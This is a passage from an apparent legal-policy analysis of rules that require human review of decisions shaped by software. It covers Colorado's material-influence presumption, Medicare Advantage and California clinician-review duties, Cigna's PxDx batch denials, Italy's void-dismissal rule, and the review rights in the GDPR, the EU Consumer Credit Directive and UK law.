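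SB 947 does not define "primarily". It could mean that the output counts for more than all the other reasons together, or that it counts for more than any other single reason. If the report made up 40 per cent of the manager's reasons and three others made up 20 per cent each, the report would be the primary reason only in the second sense. In practice the manager could not put percentages on his reasons, so a court would have to infer their relative weight from emails and files.

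The trigger is also somewhat circular. The more evidence the manager gathers, the less he relies on the software, so an employer with a few extra documents in the file can argue that it never relied primarily on the output and had no duty to corroborate it. That is harmless if the documents are good evidence, but less so if the manager collected them after making up his mind.

The word "corroborate" steers the reviewer toward evidence that supports the software's output. A manager seeking to support a dismissal may stop when he finds the supervisor's complaint and never ask about the conveyor belt. Whether the duty improves decisions will depend partly on whether courts expect him to look for evidence on both sides.

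SB 947 excludes gig workers, so unlike Article 22, it would not help drivers such as those who sued Uber in Amsterdam. Nobody can enforce it before July 2027, so there is no record yet of how employers or courts interpret it.

### Colorado's definition of influence

Colorado has gone furthest in working out how to prove that software influenced a decision. Its first AI law, from 2024, never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked it in April 2026 after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, according to the compliance company KPA. The state then replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

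The new law covers decisions in fields including lending, insurance and employment. The state's rules count loan servicing and debt collection as lending, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law has little practical effect on insurance decisions because, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), insurers subject to a separate state statute on algorithms and consumer data automatically count as compliant in their insurance business. They must still follow the new law when they hire staff.

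Software "materially influences" a decision under the statute if its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. The statute excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, as well as tools that only summarise or organise information. If a covered tool contributes to an adverse decision, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the person affected can ask for human review.

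Having a human make the decision does not exempt a tool from this law. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the law has no general exception for human review, and argues that a tool's output will usually be more than a trivial factor, because otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool. This argument is persuasive for a tool that an employer pays for and shows to its managers, but weaker for a score that comes bundled with other software and that managers ignore.

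The condition about the outcome is harder to interpret. Read strictly, it requires comparing the result with what would have happened without the output, so the low score did not affect the outcome if the retailer's manager would have rejected the applicant anyway. But the statute lists ranking and scoring among the ways an output can affect an outcome, along with "otherwise meaningfully altering" how the decision is made. This suggests that changing the process may be enough, even if the result would have been the same.

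The legislature left this problem to the attorney general, who may adopt rules that clarify the definition with presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

### From the August draft to the adopted rules

The Colorado attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 with two alternative standards for when a factor is trivial. The National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes the standard with the lower threshold, under which an output would be trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and not just because other factors mattered more. An employer could show that the output had no material influence by proving, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded her own judgment before seeing it. The Dutch data protection authority had suggested a similar procedure for testing how much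 reviewers depend on software.

After receiving more than sixty comments, the office released an interim draft on 6 October. The draft uses the alternative standard, which the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) calls closer to California's privacy rules. But it keeps a presumption of influence, which California does not have.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) describes three conditions for that presumption. The output had to be about the individual, the decision-maker had to have reviewed it, and it had to be "consistent with the outcome". If a manager reviewed an applicant's low score and rejected him, the state would presume that the score had influenced her. It would not presume this if his score had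 been high.

The attorney general adopted the final text on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the new wording of the presumption, which applies if the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". The quoted wording does not include the requirement that the output match the outcome. Instead, a deployer can use a decision that departs from the output as evidence to rebut the presumption.

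If the quoted wording is complete, this change widens the presumption, which now applies as soon as the decision-maker has seen the score, whether or not the decision matches it. If a manager rejects a high-scoring applicant, the employer now has to produce evidence that she disagreed with the software. That should be easy when the employer has kept the score and the decision.

The law may still apply if the employer hides the scores from the manager. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output can also have a material influence if it filters or narrows the information a decision-maker considers, or if the employer uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. In the retailer's case, a manager might see only a shortlist of 20 names, but the scores determined who was on it.

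### Rebutting the presumption

Staney reports a worked example about hiring from the adopted rules. A manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's score. The state presumes that the score influenced her because she saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of her review, but it can't if she simply hired the top-ranked candidate.

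The evidence has to concern the person who made the decision and how she made it. It can show that she independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and that she had enough time, authority and expertise to carry out her own review. The Spanish and Dutch authorities look for much the same things under Article 22, but Colorado makes the employer produce the evidence.

In Kaplow's terms, the presumption applies a rule first, and a standard only if the employer contests it. A computer log is enough to establish whether a manager saw a score. If the employer contests the presumption, the question becomes whether she independently analysed substantial information, which is a matter of degree. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal divided the burden similarly when it required Uber to prove that its Kraków team had made a real difference.

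An employer that rebuts the presumption avoids the duties that depend on material influence, including the duty to offer a review after an adverse decision. This is partly reasonable, because an applicant whose file got careful attention the first time has less need of a second review. But the employer is the first to judge whether its evidence is good enough, much as in New York. An applicant who receives no notice will not know about this judgment. Unlike in New York, missing records count against the employer if the attorney general investigates.

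Many firms may find it cheaper not to contest the presumption. A lender that refuses 10,000 applicants a year would need evidence for each refusal it wanted to exclude, but could send every applicant the same kind of notice almost automatically. The presumption would then lead to more notices and perhaps more requests for review, but would give underwriters no reason to read the original applications more carefully.

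### Objections from business and consumer groups

The Chamber mainly objected that the October draft confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons would fall under the presumption simply because they agreed. Crenshaw argued that this penalised accuracy and reduced the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

Agreement between a manager's decisions and a program's output is, on its own, poor evidence that the program influenced the manager. Suppose each judges 90 per cent of applicants correctly and they make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82 per cent of applicants even if the manager never looks at the program's output.

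However, a presumption can be useful even if it is weak evidence, because its purpose is to settle who loses when nobody can prove what happened. The claim about incentives also seems doubtful, because a documented independent review lets the employer rebut the presumption. The employer does lose the benefit of any review it carried out but did not record.

The Chamber asked the state to remove the condition that the output match the outcome and to rely on factors such as the reviewer's authority and independent analysis. The adopted text that Staney quotes drops the condition but keeps a presumption. This change addresses the complaint that the rule treats agreement as proof of influence, but it leaves employers with more to rebut than before.

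AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, argued in September that outcomes in high-volume lending often depend on fixed policies, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a credit score below a set minimum. It wanted such policies to count as evidence against material influence. According to Crenshaw, the October draft accepted consistently applied cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal.

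AFSA's argument works for bankruptcy. If the bank refuses every recent bankrupt, its risk model makes no difference to those applicants. A minimum credit score is different because a model produces the score. If the bank refuses everyone below 600, the score alone determines those refusals, however carefully staff chose the cut-off. In SCHUFA, the CJEU applied the law because of heavy dependence on a score, so it would be odd for Colorado to exempt such a cut-off.

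SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the state for a test based on human involvement and an exemption for software that only selects cases for a person to examine. Such selection can be harmless if the person then decides each case afresh, but it can also bias that person against the selected cases. The Dutch authority wanted to reduce this risk by mixing in random cases.

The technology association CCIA (2026) called for a higher threshold in July, comparing Colorado's law with California's privacy rules. It also proposed an opposite presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law as long as a person keeps full authority over the decision. That would bring back the problem with formal human involvement, because the manager in the retailer's example has full authority over all 300 applications, including the ones she never opens.

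Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. In July, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking the state to close loopholes in the statute. At the October hearing, EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams said that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility. New York's experience supports this concern, since outsiders have difficulty checking any exception that a deployer applies to itself. A broad presumption reduces this problem but can't remove it while deployers decide in private whether they have rebutted the presumption.

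### Limits on enforcement

Colorado's statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, but for now the attorney general cannot enforce it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that a federal court order in *xAI v. Weiser* prevents enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on a motion by xAI to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to file the motion, or until 17 December if the period runs from 19 November, but it may decide not to file.

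The order leaves the law's effective date and duties in place, but its practical effect is large because only the attorney general can enforce those duties. Rejected applicants have no new right to sue over a missing notice or a refused review, though they can still bring claims under existing discrimination law.

The adopted rules have a separate timetable. They need a formal opinion from the attorney general and a filing with the secretary of state, and become final 20 days after publication.

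Even without the court order, enforcement would be lenient at first. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if the violation can be corrected and was not knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, which is very little for checking how managers and underwriters across the state use their software.

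From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many firms it has given time to correct a violation. These figures will show how actively the state enforces the law. To work out how many decisions the trigger covers, someone would also need to know how many involved a score that the decision-maker saw, and how often the deployer concluded that the score had not mattered. Deployers must keep records for three years, but the statute does not require them to publish either number.

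## Review required for named decisions, from refused medical cover to dismissal

Colorado's law depends on how far a score influenced the manager who read it, which is hard for anyone else to prove. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by requiring review of specific decisions instead. If a clinician must review every refusal of medical cover, the insurer owes the patient a review no matter how much software contributed to the refusal, if at all. Health insurers have worked under this kind of trigger for decades, and their experience shows that a reviewer can appear to satisfy it while doing very little.

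### Refusals by Medicare Advantage plans

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. They often require doctors to get approval before an expensive treatment, a step called prior authorisation. A plan may refuse if it considers the treatment not medically necessary.

Suppose a woman has had a stroke and her doctor wants to send her to a rehabilitation hospital, but her health plan's software recommends therapy at home. If the plan expects to refuse the doctor's request, even in part, a physician or another suitable health professional must review the case before the plan issues its decision. This trigger doesn't require a clinician's review if the plan grants the request. CMS (2023), the agency that runs Medicare, requires the reviewer to know Medicare's coverage criteria and have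 expertise in the field appropriate to the requested service. In Baum and Laux's classification, the reviewer is a gate because the plan can't issue the refusal without the reviewer.

The duty is older than the 2023 rule. The previous wording, which FindLaw reproduces, required "sufficient medical and other expertise". When CMS proposed to tighten it, commenters disagreed about how to recognise the right expertise.

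Some commenters wanted the reviewer to have the same specialty as the treating doctor, which a regulator can check from the reviewer's credentials. Others suggested a minimum number of years of specialised training or relevant procedures performed. Plans objected that they could not employ a specialist in every field. One commenter added that some areas have only one or two specialists of a given type, who might review care in which they had a financial interest.

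CMS rejected the fixed requirements and left each plan to decide case by case who has enough expertise. A registered nurse can qualify. For the stroke patient, CMS would accept a rehabilitation doctor, a neurosurgeon, a physical therapist or a rehabilitation nurse. The reviewer has to be a physician only if the patient asks the plan to reconsider.

The rule therefore combines a fixed trigger for review with a standard for the reviewer's expertise. A plan knows that it must arrange a review, but not whether its reviewer meets the standard. This seems a reasonable compromise for common treatments, but it is riskier for rare ones, where a plan is most likely to settle for a generalist.

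### Predictions and individual patients

The 2023 rule also requires a plan to consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024 CMS clarified that plans may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions under this rule. But AAMC, an association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals, quotes the agency's warning against an algorithm that uses "a larger data set instead of the individual patient’s medical history".

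According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the explanation followed lawsuits against health insurers and inquiries in the US Senate. One lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth has used to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, based on what happened to similar patients. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off care that their doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. A Senate subcommittee examined refusals of post-hospital care in a 2024 report.

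Under CMS's explanation, a plan could use an estimate of 17 days to prepare for the stroke patient's discharge. It could not stop paying on day 17 because of the estimate alone if her notes showed that she still couldn't stand. However, a clinician who has seen the estimate may read the notes with 17 days in mind. A rule that names the decision settles whether the plan owes a review, but a court may still have to work out how much the software influenced the reviewer.

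A clinician's involvement has not kept mistakes rare. OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, examined plans' refusals from before the 2023 rule and found that 13 per cent of the refused prior authorisation requests and 18 per cent of the refused payment requests met Medicare's coverage rules. NARHC's *CMS Finalizes Final Rule Increasing Regulations on Medicare Advantage Plans’ Use* attributes the problems mainly to human error. The plans reversed some of the refusals, often after the patient or the provider disputed them.

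These figures do not show that review was useless, because nobody knows how many wrongful refusals the clinicians stopped. They are also a poor baseline for judging the new requirement. The same 2023 rule limited the purposes of prior authorisation, restricted the plans' own coverage criteria and required a committee to approve their policies every year, and any of these changes could explain a later fall in wrongful refusals.

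### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) describes it as a ban on refusing cover based solely on artificial intelligence. The article also reports that insurers in the state had denied about a quarter of all claims the previous year. The trigger would not apply to all of those refusals, since insurers also reject claims for reasons such as missing paperwork.

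The statute is stricter than the newspaper's summary. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" health care on grounds of medical necessity. The phrase "in whole or in part" in the same passage describes the grounds for the decision, so the rule also covers a refusal based only partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary. If no such person made the decision, it is no defence that the insurer's software was only one of several influences.

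*SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) opens with a digest of existing law, under which licensed clinicians already approved, modified, delayed or denied such requests. The new statute states explicitly that software may not take the clinician's place, a point an insurer could previously have disputed.

When a delay could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery, AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) requires the insurer to decide within 72 hours of receiving the information it needs. This protects patients from insurers that let requests wait, but an insurer with too few clinicians has to hire more, approve more requests or give each case less time.

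Other states passed laws on the same model in 2025 and 2026. Whether these laws improve on the older rules depends largely on what counts as a clinician's decision.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had been refusing claims. Many states already required an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejected it for medical reasons. Cigna's doctors signed the refusals, but former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files.

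The system was called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would pay for and the illnesses each one was covered for. When a claim arrived, an algorithm compared the treatment with the diagnosis. If the two did not match, the claim went into a batch for refusal, and a doctor signed the whole batch electronically. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

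Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the period. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

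Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. This last point is fair, although a patient who has to pay an unexpected bill may avoid the next test. The explanation about faster payment is less convincing, because Cigna's internal records listed refusals, and a former executive said the company had previously been paying these claims.

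One patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, though documenting one would almost certainly have required an earlier test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and found it justified.

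His case is one among hundreds of thousands, but it shows two different failures. The first doctor apparently did not look at the file, and the second reviewed the case but still gave a reason that made little sense. A law that guarantees enough time for each case would help with the first failure but not necessarily the second.

Maryland's insurance regulator told reporters that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. Two Cigna members have sued on similar grounds in California, claiming that the company failed to carry out the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state regulations require, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

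In principle, then, a signature alone may not be enough, but a regulator who checks a refusal letter sees a doctor's name and has no reason to suspect that the claim wasn't properly reviewed. Reporters learned about PxDx from former employees and internal documents. Counting the refusals each doctor signed would have revealed much the same, since no one doctor can properly review 121,000 medical claims in two months. Regulators could require insurers to report these counts, which would be much cheaper than studying how reviewers think.

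Such a count would catch only the extreme cases. PNHP, a doctors' organisation that campaigns for public health insurance, reposted a later ProPublica report on Cigna's targets for other decisions. In early 2022 the company's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation and four and a half for a decision about hospital discharge. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes. That limit is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, and it would be much harder to prove in court that no real review had taken place.

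### The cost of refusing a claim

The PxDx records also show that a duty to review can protect patients even when the reviewer corrects nothing. Before PxDx, Cigna could refuse a claim only after a nurse had screened it and a medical director had reviewed it. Processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives, so it was cheaper to pay small claims.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It had been paying for all of these tests without looking at the file. Cigna added the test after estimating that this would lead to more than 17,800 additional refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Having a doctor review each claim properly could have cost more than the refusals saved.

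A real duty to review therefore makes refusals more expensive, so the insurer pays some claims it would otherwise refuse. Reviewers never see those claims, so this benefit does not show up in a change rate or a net effect. It depends on the review taking some time, and it disappears when a doctor can sign 50 refusals in ten seconds. Appeals are no substitute, since Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to challenge a PxDx refusal.

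The fee also costs other customers money. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, argued that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care, and that manual review of every refusal would require many more medical directors. He is right that an insurer will pay for some useless tests if refusing them is expensive. But his argument supports having fewer reviews, and doesn't justify giving patients the impression that a doctor had considered their case, as PxDx did.

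### Medical judgement and billing errors

When a rule requires human review of a named decision, organisations have a reason to call the decision something else. Insurers refuse some claims because the treatment was unnecessary and others because the provider entered the wrong billing code. Refusals over billing codes don't need a clinician, and Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims.

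PxDx fell somewhere between a medical decision and a coding check. Cigna told van Terheyden by letter that his test was not "medically necessary", a decision that requires a doctor. Yet when its members sued, the company described the technology as a way to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures. The algorithm did compare codes, but the list it used reflected a medical opinion about which patients need which tests.

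The CMS rule requires review when a Medicare Advantage plan refuses cover on medical necessity "or any substantively equivalent term", so a plan can't avoid review by calling the treatment "clinically inappropriate". This wording makes the trigger slightly less fixed, because someone has to judge which terms are equivalent.

Germany makes a similar distinction between judgement and calculation, but uses it to permit automation. The Bundestag's *Act to Adapt Data Protection Law to Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2017) introduced Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which adds an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR for services under an insurance contract. According to the English text in activeMind.legal's *§ 37 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, an insurer may decide by software alone if it grants the customer's request.

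The insurer may also automate a decision that applies binding rules on payment for treatment. If it does not grant the request in full, it must at least give the customer the right to have a person intervene. Suppose a dentist bills €900 for work, but the official fee schedule allows only €700. The insurer's software may pay €700 and refuse the rest, as long as the customer can get a person to look at the case. If the insurer refuses because it thinks she didn't need the work, the dispute is not about the fee schedule, so the insurer needs another exception to Article 22 to automate the refusal. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* lists the other exceptions alongside section 37.

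The exception for approvals resembles the one for contracts in the 1995 data protection directive. But the approvals exception covers only services under an existing insurance contract, so insurers can't rely on it when they use software to decide whom to insure or what to charge.

Unlike the US rules, section 37 does not require a clinician to look at a refusal before the insurer issues it. That seems reasonable for the €200 difference, since a doctor has no special skill in applying a fee schedule. But section 37 would be a weak safeguard for the stroke patient, who could lose weeks of rehabilitation before anyone examined her case.

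### Suspending a platform worker's account

In employment, the closest equivalent to refusing medical cover is taking away someone's work. The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 requires a person to decide whether to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Squeglia (2026) writes in *La legge sulla IA tra finalità, prevenzione e prova* that the directive is meant to improve conditions in platform work.

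The rule would have simplified the Dutch case against Uber, because neither the length of a suspension nor the driver's contract would excuse the lack of a human decision. A regulator would only need to show that the platform suspended the account and that no person made the decision.

The drawback is delay. If a passenger reports at two in the morning that a driver seems drunk, the account stays open until an employee acts. A large platform can keep staff on duty all night, but if it gives them hundreds of alerts an hour, it will repeat the problem with Uber's team in Kraków. A small platform may find it harder to pay for night staff. Letting software suspend an account for an hour while someone investigates would be safer for passengers, but platforms could abuse the exception by renewing the suspension.

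A platform can also take away a worker's income without closing her account, by offering her fewer jobs. The directive therefore extends the duty to decisions that cause equivalent harm. This covers a driver whose offers suddenly stop, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose offers fall by 30 per cent over two months, especially if demand fell too. As with CMS's phrase about equivalent terms, the broader wording makes the duty harder to evade but the trigger less certain.

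Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these requirements into national law, so courts have had little time to interpret them. Rights in national law may also be hard to use. An Italian decree, published in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo coordinato del decreto-legge 30 aprile 2026, n. 62* (2026), deals partly with the exploitation of workers through digital platforms. According to criticism published by Astrid, an Italian research foundation, the decree gives workers a right to know how a platform decides on suspensions but no means of enforcing it.

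### Italy's rule on void dismissals

Italy went further for employees with Article 41 of Legislative Decree 179, which applies from 23 October 2026. It covers final decisions on hiring, dismissal and changes to the terms of employment, as well as disciplinary measures and performance assessments. The Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) explains that an employer using AI may not base these decisions solely on automated processing, even if the employee consents. A person with effective and independent power must make the decision.

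An employer that relies on a signature therefore takes a considerable risk. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* advises employers to check that the decision-maker can understand the information behind the output, consider the employee's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. In Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), the employment lawyer Ugo Ettore Di Stefano says the company must be able to show a process behind the signature, with defined roles for those who assess and decide.

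Dagnino, in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, doubts that the prohibition adds much to Article 22 of the GDPR. Under that article, an employer already can't normally rely on consent, because an employee is in a weak position to refuse. The main change is that an employer can no longer argue that automation is necessary for the employment contract. Dagnino also notes that the prohibition binds only employers, whereas other recent Italian rules also covered firms that hire self-employed workers. A courier who is legally self-employed would have to rely on the Platform Work Directive or the GDPR instead.

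The penalty is more novel than the prohibition. Any decision an employer makes in breach of the rule, including a dismissal, is void. Uber's French drivers waited six years for the company to be fined, and the money does not go to them. An Italian warehouse worker dismissed in violation of the rule has a direct interest in proving the breach, and does not depend on a regulator to take up her case.

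She still has to find out that software was involved. Greenberg Traurig's *Italy’s Legislative Decree No. 179 Addresses AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two duties that help. Before employment starts, the employer must tell her which aspects of her job such systems affect, how they work and how accurate they are. After a decision, she can ask a person for an explanation, which must cover AI's role and the main parameters the employer considered. The employer writes this explanation, so it may understate the software's role, but a false account would be risky if emails or computer logs later contradicted it.

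As under Article 22, the penalty depends on how the employer reached the decision, not on whether it was right. If software dismisses a packer for theft and no person made the decision, the dismissal is void, even if a camera recorded her taking the goods and any reviewer would have confirmed the decision. If a manager carefully reads a mistaken report and dismisses an honest packer, Article 41 does not help the packer, who must rely on ordinary employment law.

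Article 41 is also not limited to adverse decisions. Read literally, it would void a job offer that software alone had decided to make, punishing the successful applicant for her employer's mistake. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result. The US medical rules do not have this problem because they apply only when the insurer intends to refuse something.

A companion decree, Legislative Decree 160, creates a criminal offence connected with high-risk AI systems and the omission of human oversight measures, according to The Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026).

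### Job applicants outside the Italian rule

The Italian list includes hiring, but not searching for and selecting candidates. Under the decree, these activities do not count as a final decision to hire, even when they exclude someone from the next stage. According to Dagnino, this wording emerged after the draft had gone to parliament for its opinion, in response to requests made during the parliamentary inquiry.

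The exclusion leaves out most of the people hiring software affects. If the retailer with 300 applicants lets its software pick the 20 for interview, Article 41 can apply to at most those 20, or less than 7 per cent. The UK inquiry into recruitment found that low-scoring candidates received the least human attention, and the Italian rule excludes these candidates. Di Stefano notes that EU law treats this use of AI as potentially high-risk. He also finds it unclear whether someone who does not yet have a job can demand an explanation.

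A practical argument for the exclusion is that an employer with 20,000 applications cannot read them all closely. A duty to do so might lead reviewers to click through decisions as hurriedly as they did at Cigna. But the legislature could have required review of a sample of the rejections, or of those near the cut-off. Rejected candidates keep their rights under data protection and discrimination law, but the employer can argue under Article 22 that automated screening is necessary for a contract. That argument is probably strongest in mass recruitment.

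The exclusion may also weaken the protection for candidates who reach the final stage. As the law firms describe it, the exclusion sets no minimum length for a shortlist. An employer could let its software reduce 300 applicants to one, and the manager's only independent power would be to hire that person or nobody. A court might well treat this as an automated decision. A shortlist of three would be much harder to challenge, although the software would still have rejected 297 people without anyone reading their applications.

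## Review when the affected person asks for it

Italy's rule does not cover job applicants whom software rejects before the final stage, but data protection law may still let them ask for a person to review their application. This trigger reaches only people who know they can ask for a review and make the effort to do so.

### From refusal to review

A credit agency may merge a loan applicant's file with a stranger's, and the bank's software may then refuse her. When review depends on a request, no underwriter will see her file unless she asks, and she first has to find out that software refused her and that she has a right to human review. The bank then has to accept her request and pass it to someone who can change the result, and that person may confirm the refusal.

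Some people never ask for a review because an automated refusal looks like any other. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026) reports on a survey that 1,480 members of a citizens' panel completed for the Dutch data protection authority in April 2025. Only 39 per cent thought algorithms probably explained why several large companies had rejected the same job applicant. Another question drew on the real case of a man named Jason, who was never invited to view social housing. He learned through a data access request that software had excluded him because of an error in calculating his income.

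An organisation may not realise that it is making automated decisions. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority reported on a check of 29 debt collection agencies, some of which use algorithms to estimate the chance of recovering a debt. According to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), software made some of the agencies' decisions without any human involvement. ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* adds that the authority thinks agencies may be doing this without knowing it. Such an agency won't tell debtors that they can ask for a person to review the decision. The check does not show how common the problem is, and the agencies' trade association said it could not yet judge whether the findings reflected its members' practice.

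The next obstacle is that many people do not know about the right. In the Dutch survey, 37 per cent of respondents did not know that they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, while 89 per cent knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data and 81 per cent knew they could have it corrected or deleted.

Awareness of the right to human intervention may be even lower than the survey found. The questionnaire included an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37 per cent of respondents believed it existed. Some of those who said they knew about the right to human intervention may also have chosen it because it sounded plausible. Participants in the survey's focus groups thought the real right was important but had not known they could use it.

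Many people with a grievance do not complain. In the survey, 19 per cent said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it couldn't explain, whether or not software was involved. Of these, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent contacted the authority and 39 per cent did not complain. Of those who did not complain, 31 per cent did not know they could and 27 per cent did not know where or how. Only 15 per cent of the panel members who received the questionnaire completed it, and people who answer surveys about algorithms may be more willing to complain than most.

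A request also takes time. Under the GDPR, a firm has a month to respond and can take two more if the case is complex. By then, a rejected loan applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and an employer that rejected a job applicant may have hired someone else.

### Article 22(3) of the GDPR

When a firm relies on contract or consent to justify a solely automated decision, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the firm relies on a national law instead, that law must contain the safeguards, as the Dutch authority stressed in advice published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024).

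The article does not guarantee that people hear about the right to human intervention when they need it. The GDPR requires a firm to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to give information about their logic, but it does not include human intervention in the list of rights that a privacy notice must mention. Firms also normally give the notice when they collect the data, so a loan applicant may see it before the lender decides on the application.

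Draft Dutch guidance would go further. It was open for comment until 26 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* describes a duty to tell people about all three rights in Article 22(3). Anyone who asked would also get a personal explanation of the data used, the algorithm's main steps and how the data led to the outcome.

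That explanation could matter more to the loan applicant than the notice of her rights. If the bank told her only that her score was too low, she would have nothing specific to contest, but if it listed the debts behind the score, she would see that they weren't hers.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

From 20 November 2026, borrowers in the EU have a separate right to request human review under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225), which covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. The right applies if the lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. This condition omits the word "solely", so a bank can't avoid a request by having a clerk confirm the software's refusals. The borrower also doesn't have to show how much the automated score affected the decision.

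A credit applicant whom a bank assesses by automated processing can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. She can also give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the bank turns her down after an automated assessment, it must tell her that the assessment was automated, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the result.

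This is a clear improvement on Article 22(3), because the borrower learns of the refusal and her right at the same time. The trigger is also easy to apply, since nearly every bank uses some automated processing to assess borrowers. But the directive does not specify how thorough the review must be. A bank could give the request to someone who looks at the same score and merged file and confirms the refusal.

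### The UK's reliance on safeguards

The UK used to have the same general restriction on solely automated decisions as the EU, with the same three exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confined that restriction mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, a firm may generally let software decide if it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

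The UK therefore now relies more on review at the affected person's request. Under the old law, a firm first had to show that one of the exceptions applied, even if nobody complained. Now, if only one rejected job applicant in a hundred asks for a review, an employer may leave the other 99 cases entirely to software. The restriction still applies, however, to a health insurer that uses medical records.

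### Colorado's commercially reasonable review

In Colorado, people can request a review after an adverse decision that software materially influenced. Colorado law defines this review in more detail than Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR does. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and may not default to the software's output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors that produced it.

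The statute also lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The loan applicant could have the stranger's debts removed from the data the bank used, but she would not be entitled to a new score. She would need the reviewer to recognise that the old score was invalid because it was based on those debts.

The main limitation is that a company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review (2026), the factors in the adopted rules include the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence.

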